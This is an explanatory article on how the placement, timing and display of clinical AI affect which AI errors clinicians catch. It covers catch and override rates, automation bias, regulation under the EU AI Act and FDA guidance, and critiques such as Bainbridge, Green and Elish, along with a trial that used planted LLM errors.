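# How the placement, timing and display of AI in clinical work affect which of its errors clinicians catch

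## What clinician review of AI involves and how to measure it

In clinician review of AI, a doctor, nurse or other health professional checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop. AHRQ, the United States agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as a final filter who accepts, rejects or revises the AI's work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems, but Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that proposals for such oversight typically don't specify what it should involve.

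People who work on clinical AI disagree about how useful clinician review is. Some expect clinicians to catch most of the errors that matter, and others think they are badly suited to the job. A third group thinks it depends on where the AI is placed in the workflow, when its output appears and what the screen shows. Part of the disagreement arises because studies count different things, which can make the same reviewer appear helpful or harmful.

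### The forms of AI output

Much of the AI software clinicians review is clinical decision support, which means programs that give clinicians patient-specific advice, alerts or risk scores. The reviewer's task varies a good deal with the form of the output.

Gaube and colleagues use the example of a tool that checks head CT scans for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and adds a probability. The radiologist has to judge whether each highlighted region is blood, then search the rest of the scan for blood the tool did not mark. With a risk score, such as the estimated chance that a ward patient is developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), there is no highlighted region to check. The clinician has to weigh the score against everything else known about the patient, often before anyone can know whether the score was right.

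An alert often interrupts a clinician because a score has crossed a threshold. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. If ten of 100 sepsis alerts are for patients with sepsis, the value is 10%, and a nurse who dismisses every alert unread will be right nine times in ten. Alert fatigue means that people respond less and less to alerts after receiving many that are of little use.

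Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that produce text, add two more forms. In a chat, the model may list diagnoses with reasons, and the clinician has to compare those reasons with their own. The model may also draft a document, such as a visit note or a reply to a patient. To check a draft, the clinician has to compare each statement with what happened and notice what the draft leaves out, even though nothing in it points to the omissions.

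Sometimes the AI acts before any clinician looks at the case. In triage, it sorts cases by risk, which determines how many people look at each one and how soon. Many breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two readers assess the same image independently, and arbitration, in which a further reader or a meeting settles their disagreements. An AI can replace one of the readers or select which images get two. Either way, a person who could have corrected the AI may never see the case.

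Wrong AI outputs lead clinicians to make two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the clinician does something wrong because the AI advised it. For example, the software labels a harmless shadow on a chest X-ray as pneumonia, and the doctor prescribes antibiotics. In an error of omission, the clinician misses something because the AI did not flag it. The software might leave a hairline wrist fracture unmarked, and the doctor sends the patient home without a splint. Automation bias can cause either kind of error. It is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Anchoring is the broader tendency to stay close to the first opinion, which may be the clinician's own.

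### Five conditions for catching an error

To catch a wrong output, a clinician has to see both the case and the output, and form a judgement that the output has not influenced. They must also be able to tell from the available information that the output is wrong, and be willing to act on the disagreement. They have to keep doing all of this over time.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, draw a similar list from the philosophy of moral responsibility. They say an overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. Their list does not include steering as a separate item, but a list for medicine should, because a doctor can have every relevant fact on the screen and full authority to overrule the AI, and still let its answer influence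 how they interpret those facts.

Most obviously, reviewing an AI's output requires the clinician to see the case. AI triage can be designed so that clinicians do not see some cases. A hurried doctor may also sign an AI-drafted letter without opening the record behind it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) does not count an approval step as oversight if people approve as a matter of routine.

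Whether the AI's output influences the clinician's judgement depends partly on which comes first. In an AI-first workflow, the clinician sees the AI's answer before recording a judgement, and in an AI-second workflow, the clinician sees it afterwards. Cognitive forcing is any arrangement that makes people think for themselves, usually by requiring them to give their own answer before they see the AI's.

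A clinician's independent judgement won't catch a model's error if the clinician makes the same mistake. In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) give the example of a hypothetical hospital that checks 1,000 cases with known answers. Only the model is wrong in 60 cases, only the unaided clinician in 80, and both in 15. The model has therefore made 75 errors. Unless something prompts a second thought, even a clinician who never deferred to the model would correct at most 60 of them. Chance alone would produce about seven shared errors, and the other eight suggest that some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues would send every disagreement between clinician and model to an independent second clinician, which is arbitration in another setting.

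Acting on a disagreement with the AI may mean ordering another scan, delaying treatment or writing a justification, while agreeing usually takes a click. Persistence is also difficult. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) describes how, as the AI improves, the clinician's job changes from active clinical judgement to passively watching for rare errors, which people do badly.

### The arithmetic of review

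Three rates describe a reviewer's effect. The AI's error rate is *e*. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewing clinician corrects. The wrongful override rate, *s*, is the share of correct AI outputs that the clinician replaces with a wrong decision. Researchers who study human-AI teams call missed errors over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and wrongful overrides under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) follows this usage.

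After review, the errors that remain are the AI errors that the clinician missed plus the new ones that the clinician introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*

Without review the error rate would be *e*. Review therefore helps only if *ec*, the errors removed, exceeds (1 − *e*)*s*, the errors added.

In a hypothetical example, a clinician catches 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly overrides 3% of correct ones. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, then out of 1,000 outputs the clinician fixes 40 of the 100 wrong ones but spoils 27 of the 900 correct ones. That leaves 87 errors, so review lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.7%. If the AI is wrong in only 2% of cases, the same clinician fixes eight of the 20 errors but spoils about 29 of the 980 correct outputs. Review then raises the error rate from 2% to about 4.1%.

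The clinician reviews equally well in both cases, but in the second the AI makes fewer errors to catch and gives more correct answers that the clinician might wrongly change. Setting the two sides of the condition equal gives a break-even error rate of *e* = *s*/(*c* + *s*), which is about 7% for this reviewer. If the AI's error rate is below that, the same reviewing habits add more errors than they remove.

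These numbers are invented, but a catch rate of 40% is plausible. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians in one study caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors planted in clinical text, and clinicians in another, who had the source document beside them, found about half of the omissions.

The formula counts every error equally, so a missed cancer weighs the same as an unnecessary follow-up scan. If the eight errors caught are dangerous and the 29 introduced are trivial, review is still worth having. The values of *c* and *s* may also change as the AI improves. Clinicians who learn that the AI is usually right may override it less and so introduce fewer errors, but they may also check its output less carefully and so catch fewer. The errors that a better AI still makes may also be the ones that people find hardest to spot.

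### Two standards of success

Researchers judge human-AI teams by two standards: whether the team does better than the AI alone, and whether it does no worse than the clinician alone. Researchers who tested AI advice on heart sounds stated both, and many disputes about whether "AI plus clinician" works are about which standard applies. If the review is meant to make the AI safer, the comparison has to be with the AI alone, as in the formula above. If the clinician would make the decision anyway and the hospital is considering whether to add an AI, the natural baseline is the clinician's unaided performance.

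People working with AI outperform people alone much more often than they outperform the better of the two working separately. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields and found that teams did better than people alone but worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI with an automated pipeline. Across 420 papers, teams scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone. In the subset of experiments that also tested the AI by itself, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than the better of the two. The evidence in clinical medicine is thinner. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies. In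 those that tested the clinician alone, the LLM alone and the two together, the clinician with an LLM did not always beat the LLM alone.

In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) found that participants did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone. They gave difficult written cases to 97 participants, most of them nephrologists. Participants without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, while those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 did so in 57.5%. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. The shortfall came from correct suggestions that participants didn't use. In 178 cases the participant's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, and participants corrected only 85 of them. By contrast, of 69 answers that started out right, only one turned wrong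 after a bad suggestion. Keeping a wrong first answer after seeing a correct suggestion also counts as a wrongful override, because the final decision is wrong where the AI's was right.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalysed seven clinical studies, all AI-second. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then decided. The AI was real in the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. The published counts give these rates:

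| Study | Clinician alone wrong | AI alone wrong | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 24% | 20% | 66% | 20% | 23% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 41% | 30% | 29% | 17% | 34% |
| Spinal X-rays | 21% | 22% | 86% | 11% | 12% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 27% | 17% | 49% | 16% | 22% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 22% | 19% | 39% | 10% | 20% |
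| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 17% | 20% | 63% | 10% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 23% | 27% | 42% | 5% | 20% |

In all seven studies, the clinicians did better with the AI than without it. They did better than the AI alone in only three, and the most striking of those, the spinal study, used just twelve images. In the knee MRI study, radiologists caught two thirds of the AI's errors, compared with 40% in the example above, but their review still raised the error rate from 20% to 23% because they also overturned one in five of the AI's correct answers. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions caught fewer of the AI's errors, but their review had a better overall effect on the error rate.

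In the four studies where review added errors, the AI alone was more accurate than the clinicians alone. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap". The 2024 meta-analysis found the same pattern on a larger scale. People working with AI did better than either alone when the people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. One set of experiments it cites kept the AI's accuracy at 73% and changed the task. People who could identify birds in 81% of pictures on their own reached 90% with the AI's help. People who could spot fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time reached 69%, less than the 73% they would have reached by accepting every AI answer.

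### What overall accuracy hides

Most studies report the share of final decisions that were right. That figure combines the catch rate, weighted by how often the AI is wrong, with the wrongful override rate, weighted by how often the AI is right. It can therefore change little even when a clinician stops checking altogether. If the AI errs in 10% of cases, a clinician who had been catching 40% of its errors would lose four percentage points of accuracy by no longer catching any, but could regain nearly three by no longer overriding correct outputs, for a net loss of little more than one point.

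An experiment outside medicine showed this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, both below the 75% they would have reached by accepting every verdict. The catch rate was 43.8% in the first group and 35.4% in the second. The richer display made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, and this raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. The difference in catch rates across all the groups was within the range of chance, but the effect of the separate verdicts alone, which lowered the rate from 41.9% to 35.8%, probably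 was not due to chance.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) treat the reviewer's task as signal detection, a framework from psychology that measures separately how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how readily that person objects. A more suspicious reviewer will catch more errors but also overrule more correct outputs. To catch more errors without overruling more correct outputs, a reviewer must get better at telling them apart.

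In clinical work, the benefit of correct AI advice and the harm of incorrect advice can almost entirely cancel out. In *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026) asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound. Correct advice raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, and incorrect advice lowered accuracy. The overall effect of the AI, compared with their unaided performance, was unclear.

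How often clinicians accept the AI's advice is also a poor measure of how well they catch its errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which the AI is right two thirds of the time and people accept two thirds of its advice. Every decision is right if they reject only the wrong advice, but only a third are right if all their rejections fall on good advice. Comparing clinicians' answers before and after they see the AI's assessment is more informative. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8% after clinicians saw the assessment, with 99 answers changing from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong. Calculating a catch rate also requires splitting these counts by whether the AI was right.

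Even then, the result depends on which cases are counted. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme that classifies only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. Under this scheme, the endoscopists in the colorectal study look fairly robust, because when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64% of the time. But they caught only 42% of all the AI's errors, because on nearly half of them they had made the same mistake before seeing the AI's answer. They missed 1,666 AI errors. In about two thirds of these, their first answer was already wrong, so keeping it would not have caught the error. In the remaining third, they had the right answer and changed it.

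## The case for relying on clinicians to catch AI errors

People who trust clinician review argue that clinicians have information about the patient that the AI lacks, that clinicians and AI make different mistakes, and that someone with a licence has to answer for the decision. Doctors' organisations hold this view most firmly. Under what the World Medical Association calls "physician-in-the-loop", a licensed physician "must review and retain final authority over all AI outputs" before they affect care (WMA, 2025). The American College of Physicians likewise wants AI to complement clinicians' reasoning and decisions, not replace them (ACP, 2024).

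### What clinicians add

Decision-support software works only from the data someone has entered. Suppose a program recommends a blood thinner for a woman with an irregular heartbeat, based on her diagnosis, age and blood pressure. Her doctor has also watched her steady herself on the furniture, has heard about two falls that nobody recorded, and knows that she would rather accept some risk of stroke than take another daily drug. The recommendation may fit the recorded data but still be wrong for her, and a better model with the same data would make the same mistake.

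Some of this information only comes out in conversation. The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors in the United States. Its policy, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), treats informed consent as a dialogue between physician and patient that an AI-generated list of risks can't replace. Sterz and colleagues also report the hope that people will judge unusual cases better than AI does and will take ethics and social norms into account.

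The argument is strongest for bedside diagnosis and treatment choices, and weaker for a radiologist who looks at the same scan as the software and has never met the patient. The extra information also has to be relevant to the error; knowing a patient's wishes, for example, won't reveal a missed fracture. Still, the experiments with kidney cases, wound photographs and endoscopy images gave clinicians no patient to examine, so they may understate how many errors clinicians catch on a ward.

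A clinician who has the same information as the AI can still catch its errors if the two are wrong about different cases. If a clinician is wrong in 20% of cases, independently of the AI, the clinician's initial judgment will be right in 80% of the cases that the AI gets wrong. Real errors overlap more than that. The endoscopists in the colorectal study were initially wrong in nearly half of the cases that the AI got wrong, but they were right in the rest, so they could have caught more than half of the AI's errors.

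Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, in which clinician and AI together outperform either alone. As a safeguard, clinician review needs only to detect errors without adding too many new ones, so its defenders don't have to show synergy.

Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which operators caught errors made by automated systems. They also describe using conformal prediction to send people the cases where they can help most. A model proposes a set of answers that has a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. In some tasks, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. But when the probability is set at 95%, up to one set in 20 can lack the right answer,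 and nobody reviews such a set if it contains only one answer.

The accountability argument doesn't depend on accuracy. A harmed patient needs someone who can explain the decision and face sanctions for it, and medical boards have no power over software. FSMB therefore concludes that the physician "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". WMA agrees that final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment must always lie with the physician, but it wants developers and healthcare organisations to share legal liability in proportion to their roles.

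Accountability might also improve checking. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention, though they may also avoid overriding the AI when they would have to explain it. But holding doctors accountable doesn't give them more time or information. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

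### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act divides oversight between providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, such as hospitals, who use them. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) write in *The EU AI Act* that many clinical tools, including diagnostic software and decision support, are likely to count as high-risk. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for faults, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

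These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which is open to interpretation. The article requires two people to confirm a result separately only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't require a hospital to get a second opinion on an AI diagnosis.

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the EU AI Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the Act requires providers to make people aware of the bias, not to reduce it. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. Providers also control only some of the causes. They design the screen, but the hospital decides how many cases a doctor reviews and influences how tired the doctor is by the end of a shift. Article 26(2) requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It doesn't mention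 automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think it should cover the bias to the extent that hospitals control its causes.

They also see the opposite danger, that providers trying to show compliance may design systems that encourage people to correct too much, for instance by displaying doubts about the output. That could raise both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate.

None of these duties binds hospitals yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 113*). According to the law firm Cobalt's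 *Digital Omnibus on AI*, systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes substantially afterwards, so a hospital could use older diagnostic software for years without Article 14 covering it.

The duties may change again before they start. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a pending proposal to make medical-device law the main framework for these products. Hospitals may need the delay, because only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU survey cited by Dennstädt and colleagues felt ready for the Act.

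In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the basis for software's recommendations helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration oversees the software. Congress excluded decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device if it meets four criteria (FDA, 2026). It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

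To meet this last criterion, FDA recommends that developers state whom the software is for and what data it needs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. FDA also recommends that the software flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for each patient. The clinician can then weigh the recommendation together with "other information and factors" they know about. FDA is thus applying the argument that clinicians have information the software lacks.

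FDA accepts that this kind of review has limits. Software for urgent decisions doesn't qualify for exemption from device oversight, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice, and the agency warns that automation bias increases under time pressure. A program that estimates the future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt, but not if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained when a decision becomes "time critical".

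Reviewing the basis for a recommendation can take a lot of work even without a deadline, especially if an LLM produced it. In the commentary *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026), a physician, divides the job into three steps: checking that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, checking that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and checking that its conclusion follows and suits the patient. He finds the first straightforward and the second slow, and doubts that anyone has time for the third. The model also generates its own explanation, which may not accurately describe how it reached the answer. A clinician could therefore review the stated basis carefully and still not know the recommendation's actual basis.

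The policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) puts the burden on the individual physician. A physician who follows an AI's recommendation should be prepared to give a reason, and following it without one may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. A physician who departs from the recommendation should document why and be ready to defend the decision. The FSMB doesn't want to ban "black box" tools, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, but it expects physicians to offer a reasonable interpretation of how the tool reached its output. Physicians must also check AI-written records for accuracy.

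The policy is nonbinding, though JD Supra, a legal publisher, notes that the federation's members have authority to regulate physicians who use AI. Ashoo thinks the policy's approach to responsibility made sense in 2024, but he questions whether physicians can still verify AI output.

### What effective oversight takes

Sterz and colleagues give each of their four conditions a precise meaning:

- **Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. A doctor who can cancel an AI-generated drug order before anyone acts on it has this power. If the pharmacy ignores the cancellation, the doctor has only a "pseudo-option".
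- **Epistemic access** is enough knowledge to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. The knowledge doesn't have to be perfect.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose an action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Exhaustion can take it away, and so can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions** mean that the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving other legitimate interests their due. A reviewer who mainly wants to clear the queue may lack them.

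On this account, someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and effective oversight also requires fitting intentions. This is a problem for the argument from accountability, because a doctor who has a few seconds for each alert and can't see what data the model used may not meet the conditions for moral responsibility, even if a board can hold the doctor responsible by rule.

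Article 14 covers much of this list. Sterz and colleagues match the ability to override and stop the system with causal power and self-control, and the provisions on understanding and interpretation with epistemic access. Fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, although heavy fines encourage compliance. They also note that the article covers interpreting the system's output but doesn't mention its input. The American guidance is stronger on inputs, because FDA wants developers to identify them and report problems with them. FDA assumes that the clinician has the power and the will to disagree. FSMB relies on professional duty and the threat of discipline to secure good intentions, and expects doctors to learn about the design, training data and outputs of the tools they use.

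### What the rules assume and what they test

The table compares the rules with the five conditions for catching an error. Only the AI Act's column describes binding duties, which have not yet taken effect. In the other columns, "requires" means a recommendation or a professional expectation.

| To catch an error, the clinician must | EU AI Act | US decision-support guidance | US medical boards' policy | World doctors' statement |
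|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the case and the output | Requires an overseer, but not a review of every case | Assumes this | Requires human judgement on every output | Requires a physician to review every output |
| Form a judgement the output hasn't influenced | Requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias | Assumes this, except in urgent decisions | Assumes this | Assumes this |
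| Be able to tell that the output is wrong | Requires systems that people can interpret, and competent overseers | Requires information about the basis for the advice | Requires doctors to understand their tools | Requires outputs that clinicians can understand |
| Be willing to act on the disagreement | Requires the ability to override, but assumes the will | Assumes this | Assumes this, and requires a documented reason | Requires ways to override, but assumes the will |
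| Keep doing so over time | Requires that overseers can monitor the system, but assumes lasting attention | Assumes this | Requires continuing education | Requires refresher training and practice |

None of these rules explicitly requires anyone to measure how many wrong outputs clinicians catch. FDA comes closest to requiring a test of whether clinicians can recognize a wrong output. It says developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation. A clinician could pass such a test and still miss errors on a busy day. FSMB wants hospitals to review the efficacy of their AI tools regularly, but that would assess the tools rather than how well doctors check their outputs.

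The WMA calls for testing usability before deployment and for tracking how AI recommendations compare with final clinical decisions. A hospital could use this tracking to calculate the share of AI errors that clinicians catch only if it also found out whether the AI or the clinician was right.

The AI Act may imply more testing than it explicitly states. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that "effective" oversight means little unless someone checks whether the measures against automation bias work. They expect violations to be hard to prove, because a single bad decision rarely shows that the bias caused it. Courts would probably depend on expert witnesses, who might examine the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement by experiment, but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the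 cost on every high-risk system.

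## The case that clinician review is too weak to count as a safeguard

Critics think rules requiring clinician review give clinicians a job that people do badly, and they can cite research from long before hospitals bought AI. They also argue that requiring review does harm, because it makes weak tools look safe and leaves the clinician to take the blame. Some now add that review makes the results from strong tools less accurate.

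### What automation leaves for people to do

The classic argument comes from Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants where computers handled normal running and a human operator stood by. Engineers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the operator with the rest, mainly watching the system and taking over when it failed. Bainbridge thought people were poorly placed to do either job.

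Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Doctors who have to tick a box beside every AI result may likewise tick it without taking in the result.

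Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation removes that practice. An experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may be out of practice by the time the system fails, and handling failures tends to require unusual skill. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Doctors who trained before AI may be in a similar position to those former manual operators.

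A plant installs a computer because it controls the process better than a person, then asks a person to check its decisions. If the computer weighs more variables than the operator can, and does so faster, even an alert, well-practised operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A nurse who sees a sepsis score built from dozens of measurements can tell whether the patient looks ill, but can't recalculate the score.

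Toma and Yusupov (2026) argue in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* that AI performs reliably on common presentations and fails on rare ones, so automating routine work leaves clinicians with only the most difficult diagnoses. Those clinicians would also have fewer ordinary cases for comparison.

The half-hour limit for industrial plant operators doesn't carry over directly to a pathologist, who has to give a diagnosis for every slide rather than just watch a dial. It fits better where the AI is nearly always right and the clinician only confirms its results, as with a long queue of scans marked normal. Bainbridge suggests giving operators regular hands-on work and simulator practice rather than removing them, and concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. Such training could be expensive for a hospital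 that bought AI to save clinicians' time.

### How a review requirement can protect the tool

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight gave official guidance, and ten concerned two controversial American tools that score people's risk, one of them used in child welfare. Green concluded that most research found people unable to do the oversight the policies required.

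On this account, ineffective review does harm. An agency might hesitate to let an inaccurate or biased tool make decisions alone, but feel able to adopt it if an official has to approve each decision. If the official can't correct the tool, the same errors reach the public with legal approval, and the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use a tool. The agency would have to justify the tool in writing and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the tool. Adding a human reviewer would not make a tool acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted.

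Green was writing mainly about courts, police and welfare offices, though he says much of his analysis applies outside government. Medicine has protections that a welfare office may lack, including regulators who assess many devices before sale. But the American exemption for decision-support software comes close to the pattern he describes. It relies on professionals to review the basis for a program's recommendations, and busy ones may seldom do so.

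Even a careful reviewer of individual cases would miss some errors. *Who's really in the loop?*, an article in *The Lancet*, calls human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance". It partly blames the constraints under which clinicians work, and also argues that oversight built around a single neutral reviewer misses harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. Suppose an AI always slightly underestimates pain in older women from one ethnic minority. Each score may look reasonable to the doctor who sees it, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of patients.

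*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the way blame falls on human operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a critical tank, and other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water. They shut off emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, and over a third of the uranium core melted. A front-page headline soon blamed "human error". The coverage gave less prominence to the managers' failure to act on weeks of trouble with clogged filters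 and the designers' omission of the indicator.

The operators at Three Mile Island made what researchers studying clinical AI would call a wrongful override. They reversed a correct automatic response because the display misled them. The accident therefore illustrates two of the critics' concerns. A person overseeing an automated system can add an error as well as miss one, and can then be blamed for a fault in the design.

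In *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* analysis, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) give the example of an endocrinologist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and the doctor may be liable for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the AI turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that this arrangement moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

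Elish's argument is about who gets blamed for errors, so it can't establish how many get through. A doctor could be blamed unfairly and still catch most of them. The argument does suggest why a poor review process might last, since a developer has less reason to fix a confusing screen if the doctor who misreads it takes the blame.

### A trial with planted errors

As direct evidence, critics often cite *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), a randomised trial later published in a NEJM Group journal. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training in what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. These physicians should have done well if training were enough to make clinicians good reviewers.

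Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use conventional resources and, if they wished, read recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. For 22 physicians, the recommendations were unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

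The main outcome was a diagnostic reasoning score. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, for giving findings for and against each, for their top diagnosis and for proposing sensible next steps. Three assessors marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

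Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages probably understate the damage in the cases with errors, because half the cases in the flawed group had none. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the adjusted fall in top-choice accuracy on those cases was about 37 points. On the same assumption, physicians still put the right diagnosis first in 54% to 62% of the flawed cases, depending on whether the adjusted or raw difference is used. That isn't a true catch rate, since some physicians may never have read the bad advice. The result is far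 from blind acceptance, but a hospital would want much better from its last safeguard.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from a human colleague has the same effect. A senior consultant's confident but mistaken opinion may also mislead a doctor. They read the trial more as evidence of how misinformation affects diagnosis than as evidence of automation bias.

The trial can't settle this, because both of its groups received advice labelled as ChatGPT's. A trial that could separate the explanations would need at least four groups solving the same cases. Two would read advice attributed to ChatGPT, one with errors and one without. The other two would read the same words attributed to a colleague. The part of the harm that comes specifically from automation would then be:

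automation effect = (fall caused by wrong AI advice) − (fall caused by the same wrong advice from a colleague)

If wrong advice lowered scores by 14 points under both labels, the automation effect would be zero. If it lowered them by 14 points under the AI label and five under the colleague's, the effect would be nine. Comparing two differences takes more data than measuring one, so this design would need roughly four times as many physicians, or about 176, for the same precision. A fifth group with no advice would show whether physicians score lower with flawed advice than with none, which the original trial also couldn't measure.

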